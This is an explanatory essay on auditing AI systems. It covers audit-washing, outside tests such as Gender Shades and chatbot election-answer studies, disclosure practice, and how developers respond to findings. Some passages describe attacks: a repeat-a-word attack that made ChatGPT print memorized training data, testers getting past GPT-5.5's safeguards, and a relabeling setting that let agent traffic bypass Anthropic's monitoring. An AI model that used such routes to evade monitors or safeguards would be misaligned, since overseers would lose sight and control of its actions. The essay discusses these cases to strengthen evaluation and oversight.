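The campaigners fear that a weak evaluation reassures people more than it should. The auditing field's term for this is *audit-washing*, which means using an inadequate audit to claim credit for meeting a norm or a law. The German Marshall Fund gives an example from privacy regulation. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get outside assessments of its privacy program, but these measure the company against its own goals instead of an external standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period the assessment covered, including in cases suggesting that Google had broken federal wiretapping law.

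An audit can fall short even when the auditors are honest and willing to criticize. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit. In their 89-page final report in 2020, the auditors called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal" and described its decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump as a significant setback for civil rights. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would adopt more of the proposals, but not all. No one had set a benchmark or given anybody the power to enforce the findings, so Facebook could fail the audit and still take credit for commissioning it. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, later maintained that it had produced important results, which the company's next crisis overshadowed.

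The New York audits contain cruder examples. One audit relied entirely on test data but came with a dashboard in which every result was green. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases," but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

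A reader can often spot audit-washing without any technical skill. The warning signs are that the company wrote the criteria, the full report is unavailable, the auditor has never failed a client, or nobody has to act on the findings. The quickest check is to compare the company's announcement with the auditor's conclusion. For example, a vendor may announce that independent experts found its tool free of bias when the auditor concluded only that, among applicants whose sex and race were on record, the tool selected men and women at similar rates last year.

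## Exposing harms from outside

A vendor can announce that independent experts found its hiring tool fair, but it can't easily stop a reporter from sending the tool two hundred test applications and publishing the results. Applicants the tool rejected may have no other help, because they aren't the vendor's customers. Raji and colleagues point out that internal reviews mostly serve customers and regulators. Makers of policing software, for example, naturally prioritize the police who use it, even if residents want something different.

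An uninvited tester can take up the applicants' question because she chooses her own target. She also decides what to publish and when, and she isn't hoping for another contract, so she won't lose business by reporting a harsh finding. But she works without the company's records and usually without legal protection. Birhane and colleagues add that companies may retaliate against such testers or attack their methods once the results are out.

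She also has few tools for the parts of the job that matter most for exposing harms. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 audit practitioners and cataloged 390 auditing tools. Only 45 of the tools help auditors decide which systems and harms to investigate. Tools for communicating results and campaigning for change were also much less common than tools for measurement.

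### When shame works

Public exposure works by prompting other people to act. After a newspaper reports the result, customers threaten to leave, a regulator opens a case, or a lawyer finds a client. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations with lawsuits, congressional hearings, suspended sales and redesigned products, but Birhane and colleagues call such effects "fairly uncommon."

The result has to make sense to someone who will read about it for thirty seconds. "The software mistakes one dark-skinned woman in three for a man" will spread much further than a table of correlation coefficients. The result also has to name the company. Researchers sometimes withhold vendors' names out of caution, but then no vendor is embarrassed. Naming several competitors is better still, because each will worry that the others will fix the fault first.

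Even a clear result that names the company may not change its behavior if its buyers don't care. A firm that sells to the public has customers who read the news, but one that sells to police departments may have customers who are satisfied with the product as it is. The company's response also depends on how much the fix would cost. It will retrain a model to stop bad press, but it will resist much harder if it makes its money from the harmful practice.

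### Gender Shades

The best-known attempt to shame companies into fixing an AI product is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

Buolamwini and Gebru first needed a more balanced set of photographs. In some of the collections researchers then used, less than a quarter of the faces were female, and in some only about one face in twenty was darker-skinned. They assembled pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. About 45% were women, and 46% had darker skin, judged on a scale dermatologists use. In May 2017 they ran the same pictures through all three products and counted the errors separately for darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men.

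Microsoft's product was wrong about 6% of the time overall, but it misjudged 20.8% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. The other two products misjudged more than a third of darker-skinned women.

On December 19, 2017, the researchers sent the companies a version of the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times covered the study on February 9, 2018, and linked to the published version, which named the companies. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after the December notice, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190 days.

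*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the original study had not named.

| Product | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
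| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM had published a much lower error rate for darker women, 3.5%, from its own imitation of the test on its new version. The rate was lower because IBM counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, while the retest counted every answer. IBM's figure is the relevant one for customers who discard all the doubtful answers, and the retest's is for those who use whatever the software returns.

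Neither study was perfectly independent. Gender Shades lists Gebru's employer as Microsoft Research, so one of its two authors worked for a company they tested, and that company's product performed best. Buolamwini, the other author, later helped to assess the study's effect. Neither tie is a good reason to reject the numbers, since the original paper explains how to rebuild the test and Microsoft's result of one error in five was still poor. But Gender Shades was not the work of outsiders with no connection to the industry.

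### Did the naming cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini compare the companies that were named with the ones that weren't. In August 2018, the three named companies' products all had lower error rates than those of the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. This comparison doesn't show that being named caused the difference, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Their products might have improved just as fast from a worse starting point, or not at all.

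Five products are also very few. If naming had no effect and the products ranked by luck alone, the three named products would still take the top three places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick three products out of five. The evidence is weaker than even that figure suggests, because nobody assigned the companies at random. Buolamwini and Gebru chose theirs partly for market share. The follow-up added Amazon after its sales to police became public, and Kairos because it had responded to the first study.

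The details outside the table are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and both released them within about six months of the notice. The biggest gains were for darker women, the group the study had highlighted, but this is weaker evidence because the products already made almost no errors on lighter men and had little room to improve there.

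The publicity may also have pushed Amazon and Kairos, which the study did not name, to improve. If so, the gap between the named and unnamed companies understates what the study achieved. Kairos's chief executive responded to the study publicly, but months later the company's product still misclassified more than one in five darker-skinned women, so any such pressure wasn't enough to fix the problem.

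The exposure seems very likely to have sped up the fixes at IBM and Microsoft, but nobody can say by how much. To measure the effect more reliably, researchers could secretly test products from a dozen companies, name some of the companies at random, and test all the products again a year later. But they would have to keep quiet for that year about faults at the unnamed companies, which is hard to defend if the products are hurting people.

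### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

Chatbots are harder to test this way than face software, as a dispute over the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to question ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The testers copied the wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resembled what voters type.

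Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics sampled from seven AI services in October were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each service supplied an equal share of the answers, the average for the other four was about 7%.

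The 14% therefore does not measure a voter's chance of getting a bad answer, which depends on the service the voter uses. The figure also leaves out people who got no answer. On the questions that the testers asked in both languages, the services refused or failed to answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% in English.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the method, arguing that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

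Anthropic's objection is fair to raise, because voters mostly use chatbots on a website or in an app. The nonprofit could settle most of the argument by publishing separate error rates for the website and the developer interface. Suppose, for illustration, that half of Claude's answers came through each. If the website's answers were wrong only 10% of the time, the developer interface's answers would have to be wrong about 57% of the time to produce the overall rate of one in three. Gender Shades used only developer interfaces, but the customers for those products were developers, so the testers used the products just as buyers did.

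The testers could have anticipated the objection. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts had rated five models' answers to voters' questions, also through developer interfaces. The organizers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One model answered that Californians could vote by text message, which nobody in the United States can do.

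Chatbots may have become far more reliable since 2024, but the drop from half in 2024 to 14% in 2026 doesn't establish this, because the tests used different questions and different definitions of an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a September 2026 study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. That figure may be so much higher than October's because an answer can be incomplete without stating anything false. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) separates the problems more carefully, scoring six models on accuracy and timeliness, how they handle contested claims, the sources they cite, and whether their answers get worse in Spanish.

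Outside testers also have interests. The October research included attack lines aimed at Democratic candidates, with no mention of a matching set for Republicans, and Dewey Digital's co-founder said the data would help people prepare "AI strategies." A reader might reasonably distrust such a team's account of political bias. Its findings about voting-logistics errors are much safer to rely on because anyone can check the answers against the state's published rules.

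### Grocery prices and a regulator

A test of Instacart, the US grocery delivery company, shows how much a regulator can add. In December 2025 the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, published an experiment in which 437 volunteers in four cities looked up the same items from the same shop at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was as much as 23% above the lowest. Instacart owned the AI pricing firm Eversight, whose software let retailers test different prices.

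Eight days later, Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission had sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, a legal order to hand over information. The agency would not confirm an investigation but said it was disturbed by the press reports. On December 22, less than two weeks after publication, Instacart ended all its item price tests.

Instacart's pricing was close to an ideal subject for outsiders because anyone can understand two prices for the same eggs. The volunteers shopped simultaneously, so Instacart couldn't attribute the gap to prices changing during the day. But they couldn't see how the software decided who paid more. Instacart said that its price tests were random and didn't use shoppers' personal data. A government could settle that question by demanding the company's records, but the volunteers had only screenshots.

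We can't tell whether the regulator, angry customers or the fear of new laws changed Instacart's mind. That may not matter much to a tester, because the experiment gave the regulator, customers and lawmakers something to act on within the same fortnight.

### Running a test that survives the reply

A company's first response to a bad result is often to say that the testers did it wrong, so an outsider should prepare for that argument before collecting data. A reporter who wants to test the hiring tool could take these steps.

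1. Write down the question and what will count as a failure. If she decides later, the vendor can say that she went looking for the worst number.
2. Use the tool as applicants meet it. If she has to use another interface for speed, she should run a sample through both and publish the two results.
3. Save every application and every complete response, with the date, time, account and settings. She should leave a copy with a lawyer or a library so that nobody can accuse her of editing it.
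4. Record the version. If the vendor doesn't show one, she can send the same control application every morning, and a sudden change in its score suggests an update.
5. Repeat each test. If a system fails one time in ten, the vendor has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong when it tries once. With 20 tries, the reporter has an 88% chance of catching at least one failure, and she can report the rate instead of an anecdote.
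6. Ask a skeptic to attack the analysis before the vendor does.
7. Decide whether to warn the vendor and how long to wait.

Testing under realistic conditions can harm bystanders. If fake applications reach a real recruiter, they take up her time and may push a real applicant down the list. The reporter should send only as many as are needed for a statistically reliable result and withdraw any that get an interview.

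### Warning the company first

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about how to disclose the problems they find. Many now follow *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the company privately, gives it a fixed time to respond, and then publishes whether or not the company has fixed the problem. The Gender Shades researchers copied this procedure. The companies had 52 days between the researchers' notice and the first newspaper article to prepare a response, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside the original ones.

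Warning a developer privately before publishing is most valuable when the finding also shows readers how to carry out an attack. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, eventually began to print passages it had memorized in training, including people's contact details. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who discovered the attack, told OpenAI on August 30, 2023 and published 90 days later. If they had published at once, anyone could have copied the attack while it still worked.

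The case for immediate publication is stronger when the people at risk can protect themselves. A voter who knows that chatbots get deadlines wrong can check the state's website instead. Innovating for the Public Good published its October results eight days before the election, when registration had already closed in many states. A 90-day wait would have delayed them until after the election, too late to protect any voters. In such a case, a tester could send the companies their chatbots' wrong answers in the morning and publish that afternoon.

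After a warning, the company may also fix the fault quietly and dismiss the tester's report as out of date, or ask its lawyers to stop publication. The reporter can reduce the first risk by keeping dated evidence. It is also safer for her not to send the whole test, because a vendor with all two hundred applications can adjust the tool to treat those two hundred well. None of the companies had received the Gender Shades photographs before the August retest, which makes the improvement more believable.

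I would give the company notice before publishing in most cases, even if it's only a day. The company may spot a mistake, and a story that includes its best answer is harder to dispute later. How long to wait should depend on who would use the information first, attackers or the people it would help.

### Protecting good-faith testers

Testers can get into trouble even if they do all this well. Terms of service often forbid the ordinary tools of an outside test, such as automated queries, fake accounts and attempts to get around safeguards. In 2020 a US federal court ruled that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the main computer fraud law, in a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job sites with invented profiles. But the company can still close a tester's account or sue her. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the nonprofit published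 reports on hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the suit the next year because he thought X was trying to punish the group for its speech, but by then the group had spent months defending itself.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbor*, a company won't sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a *technical safe harbor*, it won't suspend their accounts for that research. The second promise matters because a suspension can end a project overnight and costs the company nothing. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films.

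If a company alone decides who counts as a good-faith researcher, it can favor researchers who go easy on it. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, or at least giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Companies reasonably worry that someone stealing dangerous information can claim to be doing research. Protecting testers only if they report what they find and don't use it against anyone would exclude most of these people. The larger weakness is that companies promise this protection voluntarily. Their promises also bind only the company, so a prosecutor or a film studio could still take the tester to court.

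The second proposal, from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), is to create a standard flaw report, company programs that accept many kinds of flaw, and a shared center that passes each report to every developer the flaw may affect. Without these, someone who finds that one chatbot gives the wrong voting deadline and suspects that six others do too would have to find seven contact forms, some of which accept only security bugs. The software industry has had common systems for reporting security holes for many years.

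AI flaws fit that model imperfectly. A security hole is usually either present or absent, but a chatbot may answer the same question wrongly one day and correctly the next, and people may disagree about whether an answer is wrong. A standard report would still help by requiring testers to state the version, the exact input and how often the failure occurred. The center would need to keep dangerous details private at first and publish them eventually, or companies could use it to bury complaints.

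New laws could also make testing harder. Under a broad reading of California's law on registering AI auditors, a newspaper could break the law by testing a hiring tool without registering.

### What exposure can't repair

Outside testers usually find a fault after it has harmed people. The improved face software did not help anyone the old versions had already misjudged, and Instacart's shoppers had already paid. If records survive, a published test may help some victims claim compensation, so testers have reason to find out when a fault began as well as whether it exists. With only public access, though, they often won't know when it began or what caused it.

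Companies also tend to fix only what the testers measured. Blocking requests for ChatGPT to endlessly repeat a word stops one attack, but the model still contains the memorized text, as Nasr and colleagues warned. The companies tested in Gender Shades improved at telling men from women, but the US standards institute later found large racial gaps in a different task, matching photographs of the same person.

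Some fixes create new harms. IBM responded to criticism of its data by building a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be included. Companies can also use successful tests as advertising. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, claimed to be completely accurate for every demographic group according to a method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the main complaint about Clearview, which was how it had obtained people's photographs.

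A tester can partly guard against narrow fixes by keeping a second set of cases secret and using it for the retest. If the hiring vendor repairs its tool after the newspaper story, the reporter should test it again with new applications that include employment gaps for illness as well as maternity leave.

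## Getting findings acted on and combining reviews

A reporter can retest the hiring tool as often as she likes, but the vendor still decides whether to repair it. Outside evaluators of frontier models have the same problem. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, found a public record of the developer taking specific action for only about one in seven serious findings.

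### What the Belfer study counted

The team gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from these reports and classified 211 as adverse. To count as adverse, a finding had to be an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and point to a possible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks. Using the developers' frameworks makes it hard for a company to reply that the evaluators invented the risk.

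The team then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response to each of the 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk. A response counted if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The team found no such response for 154 of the findings (86.0%). It documented policy uptake by governments for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and binding action in only one case. No developer appears to have replied publicly to the study.

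The 86% can include findings that companies acted on. Suppose evaluators show that three chatbots will explain how to make a poison. One company retrains its model and credits the evaluators, another retrains its model and tells nobody, and the third thanks the evaluators and changes nothing. Only the first company counts as having responded, although the second protected its users just as well. A company that announces a fix without linking it to the evaluation doesn't count either.

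If companies had fixed half of the 179 problems but credited the evaluators for only 28% of those fixes, the team would have found the same result. Developers also had less than four months to address the newest findings. The study therefore measures how often an outsider can confirm that a company acted, and the true repair rate could be much higher.

A developer can also say publicly that it has fixed a problem when outside testers can't properly check the fix. After the UK AI Security Institute got past GPT-5.5's protections against malicious cybersecurity requests, OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and confirmed this through its own red teaming. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so users had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

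Researchers could learn more by rerunning the evaluators' original tests on current models. If an attack no longer works, the developer has probably fixed the weakness, though perhaps by accident during unrelated training. An attack that still works rules out a quiet fix.

Casper was already a prominent advocate of deeper access for auditors and co-wrote the proposal for embedded assessments, so his team unsurprisingly wants formal duties for companies. His views don't change the counts, but deciding whether a response is "proportionate" takes judgment, so someone with different views should recode a sample.

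The results give some support to campaigners such as Gabriel Alfour, who argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* that the theory of change behind evaluations is broken. Evaluators can't pass a law that forces companies to act on findings, but they can ask for a contract that requires companies to respond to them.

### Duties that other industries impose

The Belfer team compared evaluators of frontier models with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. Apart from access, these mechanisms would require the company to answer by a deadline and prove that it made the repair, and would require someone else to test the repair.

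The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can't order changes. But by law the Transportation Department must answer each recommendation the board sends it within 90 days, either giving a timetable or explaining its refusal. The board then publishes its view of the answer. The Food and Drug Administration has more power over drug factories. After its inspectors list their objections, the company normally has 15 working days to reply. If the agency sends a formal warning letter, it closes the case only after it has checked the corrections, often by inspecting the factory again.

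Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for embedded assessments. The developer would make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. It would publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt and how, then report its progress. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to a government if that failed. The evaluators would publish reports at least quarterly, listing the recommendations the developer had not yet addressed.

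Companies may object that crash investigators and drug inspectors work from settled standards, while experts still argue about what many AI evaluations mean. That is a good reason not to make developers obey every recommendation, but they should still have to respond, because a developer that thinks a finding is wrong can explain why. The crash investigators' arrangement, which requires an answer but not compliance, therefore suits voluntary AI evaluations well. It would not be enough for a model that could cause a disaster before the 90 days were up.

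A duty to answer can also produce empty answers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which is about control over frontier AI, suggests that a substantive answer needs four things: a named person, a date, a number, and a way to stop the release that has been used or independently tested. A company whose stop has been neither used nor tested should say so. "We are continually strengthening our safeguards" meets none of the four requirements. A promise that a named engineer will cut an attack's success rate from 40% to below 1% by May 3 meets the first three. To meet the fourth, the company would have to show, through past use or an independent test, that someone can hold back the release if the engineer misses the date.

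### What to settle before testing starts

Upstart and its monitor found it hard to agree on a standard once both could see whom it favored. Agreeing on what happens after a finding is hard for the same reason, so the company and the reviewers should sign terms like these before the first test.

1. One named person at the company answers for every finding and has the authority to delay the launch.
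2. She accepts or disputes each finding in writing within ten working days, and sets a date for each repair she accepts.
3. Certain results stop the launch automatically. The agreement lists them, and says who can lift the stop.
4. To prove a repair, the company shows the original test failing before the change and passing after it.
5. The reviewers, not the company, then run new versions of the test on the exact system that will go into use. The budget sets aside money for this.
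6. The reviewers may publish the findings, the company's answer and, if it misses the deadline, the fact that it gave none.
7. Disputes and missed deadlines go to someone above the person responsible, such as a committee of the board.

The publication term may be the hardest to get. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. A narrow right to remove trade secrets would address that concern. Reviewers should settle the term before they start, because a company has the strongest motive to ask for more control after it has seen a bad result.

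Automatic stops that depend on many tests can be triggered too often by false alarms. Suppose a launch depends on 20 tests, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm. A sound system has an 88% chance of failing at least one. If a failure counts only when it happens again in a fresh run, and false alarms in the two runs are unrelated, the chance falls to 18%. Without the second run, managers would be used to overriding the stop by the time a real failure came.

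*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a stop of this kind. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research that an AI system had largely produced and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, they would pause work on it and hold any release that depended on it, though they could appeal. Work would resume only after the auditor verified that they had closed the gap in their understanding. A unit that kept failing would lose its authority to release anything.

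The proposal is untested, and a developer racing its competitors may not accept it, but its sequence is worth copying. The work stops first, the check on the repair covers only what failed, and the restriction stays until someone has verified the repair, even if a manager has promised to make it.

Developers have their own reasons to want written triggers. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, the order came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards, rather than from a systematic evaluation. That company alerted officials who had played no part in earlier safety evaluations. Third Way contrasts this with the treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has similar capabilities. Even if the suspension was justified, Anthropic could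 not have known beforehand what result would trigger it.

### How one review feeds the next

No single review can do everything people want. Bogen recommends that less independent and more independent reviewers share their findings with each other. The order in which they work greatly affects what each can add.

Open exploration should come early because it produces ideas for specific tests. When METR's staff member attacked Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, one weakness was that the monitors covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. A checklist written beforehand would probably have missed this, but a test for it is easy to write once the weakness is known. After every update, engineers can change each label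 in turn, have an agent do something forbidden, and check whether the alarm goes off.

An interview can lead to a test in the same way, which is useful because a remark might be only one person's impression. If a recruiter says that nobody opens low-scored applications, the employer can count how many of those applications recruiters opened in the month before the trial and the month after.

Internal records let outsiders verify far more than they could test themselves. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* separates producing facts from analyzing them, two jobs that people often treat as one. Its author suspects that outsiders should produce only a small part of the facts about a frontier model's risks, and that the people who try to break into a system needn't work for the organization that judges the overall evidence. This division would make good use of scarce reviewers.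 It would also give the company much influence over the conclusion, so the analysts need to repeat a random sample of its tests and check its records for gaps, as METR did with OpenAI's transcripts.

An external finding should reopen the internal review. The company should ask why its own tests missed the fault and where else the same weakness might exist. If it repairs only the reported case, the next outsider will probably find a similar fault.

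When the university team reports a fault to the vendor, it should hand over a few example résumés and keep the rest for the retest.

Earlier results also go out of date. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only within a stated boundary that specifies the system's version, its permitted uses, the people it affects and what the reviewers left out. A new version or a new group of users needs to be checked again. They point out that the same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and that only the screening might call for an independent review. Someone combining reviews can therefore reuse an old result only for the parts of the system and its setting that haven't changed.

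### A complete plan for the hiring tool

The plan below is invented, including every number. The employer has $200,000 and 18 weeks to decide whether to switch the tool on. The university team is the one the vendor did not choose.

| | Explore (weeks 1–3) | Repair (weeks 4–7) | Try out (weeks 8–15) | Verify (weeks 8–18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Discover harms nobody has listed | Catch errors internally | Inform the employer | Give applicants and courts a result they can believe |
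| Question | How might this tool hurt applicants? | Does a one-year employment gap change the score, and why? | Does the tool predict good hires better than our recruiters do? | Is women's selection rate at least 90% of men's? |
| Reviewer | University interviewers | The vendor's engineers | The employer's analysts | University statisticians |
| Access | 20 recruiters, 20 rejected applicants and a demonstration | Code, training data and earlier test results | The exact version for sale, plus records of 500 past hires | Scores for 400 women and 400 men, plus the vendor's fault log |
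| Publication | A summary without names | None, but the university team gets the full fault log | An internal report | A full report within 30 days, whatever the result |
| Recipient | Head of recruitment and the vendor's product manager | The vendor's product manager | Head of recruitment | The employer's board, then the public |
| Trigger for action | Any serious harm becomes a written test | The gap changes the score in more than 10 of 200 matched pairs: no trial until repaired | The tool does no better than the recruiters: no purchase | Below 0.8: the tool stays off. From 0.8 to 0.9: another month of testing |
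| Follow-up | New interviews three months after launch | The university team tests 200 new pairs | Repeat after every update | Repeat on new applicants after six months |
| Share of budget | 15% | 10% | 25% | 30% |

The remaining 20%, or $40,000, pays for retests. Without this reserve, the employer could spend everything on finding faults and have nothing left to check the repairs. The vendor pays its own engineers, and the 10% for the repair stage covers the university team's work on the fault log. During the trial, the recruiters work as before and don't see the scores, so a bad tool can't yet hurt anyone.

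The verification column has a middle band because a sample of 800 people isn't very precise. Suppose the tool's true selection rates are 30% for women and 40% for men, a ratio of 0.75. It would still pass a single cutoff at 0.8 by luck about one time in four, but the middle band reduces its chance of going straight into use to about 3%. The band can also delay good tools. One that really selects 35% of both groups has about a one-in-seven chance of scoring below 0.9, which will usually delay its use by a month. After that month, the employer pools all the results, and the tool must reach 0.9 or stay off.

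To see how the stages might work together, suppose the interviewers meet several rejected applicants who had taken a year off because of illness. The vendor has already fixed the way its tool handles maternity leave, but when its engineers test gaps for illness, the score changes in 60 of 200 pairs. They fix that too and report success. The university team then writes 200 new pairs and finds that the score changes in 14, more than the limit of 10. The engineers investigate and discover that the tool also marks down the part-time work that many people do after an illness. Fixing that brings the number down to six, and the trial can begin three weeks late.

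The delay in that story is a drawback for the employer, and a manager under pressure might have accepted 14 as close enough. The agreement prevents this only if the product manager signed it and the employer is willing to walk away.

The plan has no column for exposing harms publicly, because the employer can't commission an uninvited critic. But the employer can still make use of such critics' work. Its contract could stop the vendor from suing or blocking people who test the tool in good faith, and provide an address where they can send their results. Any credible report sent there would reopen the repair stage. Journalists should still be free to publish without using the address, since their reporting may implicate the employer.

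### What changes for a frontier model

A developer about to release a frontier model faces the same choices, but it must first decide whether staff may use the model internally, with tools and network access, and then whether to release it to the public. Reviewers need to start before internal use begins, because a review that starts a few weeks before the public launch would miss an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

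The exploration also has to cover more ground, because a general-purpose model has no single task and affects no fixed group of people. Biologists, security specialists and people who study emotional dependence would each look for different things. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded outside evaluators cover at least three areas of a developer's internal use of AI: how the developer monitors its agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. The developer's staff would still run most of the tests, and the evaluators would repeat some and design others.

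Agreements with outside evaluators need exact terms for time and access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that these evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, and that the European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A contract could instead give the evaluators 20 working days with a nearly finished model and another five with the final configuration. The British institute lacked those last five days with GPT-5.5. A developer will most want to cut that final period because the launch date is fixed by then.

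Evaluators should test the model both with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that independent evaluators mainly tested models with the safeguards in place. Two models might each answer 2% of dangerous requests with their safeguards on, but with the safeguards off, one might answer 4% and the other 90%. They look equally safe to an evaluator who sees only the finished products, but the second is far more dangerous if somebody steals the weights or finds a way past the safeguards. Testing both ways also helps show what a repair did. If the second model still answers 90% without safeguards after a repair, the developer has blocked the dangerous answers but left the ability in the model.

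The findings go to the senior employee responsible for safety, who can hold the release, and to the board committee that oversees her. The evaluators can say publicly on launch day that a serious finding is unresolved, and can publish the details of any working attack once the flaw is fixed. If the developer releases the model despite a trigger, the committee should record its reasons, and the evaluators should be free to say publicly that the developer did so.

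Follow-up never really ends for a frontier model, since developers keep changing the model, its tools and its safeguards. This is the best argument for keeping evaluators on site, where they can follow a repair to completion and check that it still works after the next change, without negotiating a new visit each time. A risk of long stays is that evaluators may come to see their hosts as colleagues. Charnock et al. suggest that off-site staff from the evaluators' organization periodically review the findings.

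All of this costs more than the employer's plan, but a frontier developer can easily afford it. The developer is more likely to run short of qualified people and time before the launch, so it should reserve some of both for retests, just as the employer reserves money.

### Mismatches and their symptoms

A review that doesn't suit its aim often looks successful at first, because the reviewers deliver a competent report on time. The following are signs of a mismatch.

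| Mismatch | Symptom |
|---|---|
| A private report that is supposed to create public pressure | Executives thank the reviewers, and nobody outside knows what to demand |
| Open exploration as proof of safety | The company announces that testers "found no major issues" but can't say what they tried or how often |
| One fixed metric as a search for new harms | The score is excellent every year, and the complaints are about something else |
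| A staff review as assurance for outsiders | People ask for the evidence, and the company repeats the conclusion |
| Queries alone as a way to find a cause | The report recommends "improving fairness," and the engineers don't know what to change |
| Journalists as the early warning system | Every serious fault comes to light after it has hurt someone |
| A finding sent to someone who can't act on it | The same finding appears in next year's report |
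| A test of one version as clearance for the next | The version number in the report doesn't match the one in use |
| A repair that only the company has tested | The fault returns in a slightly different form |
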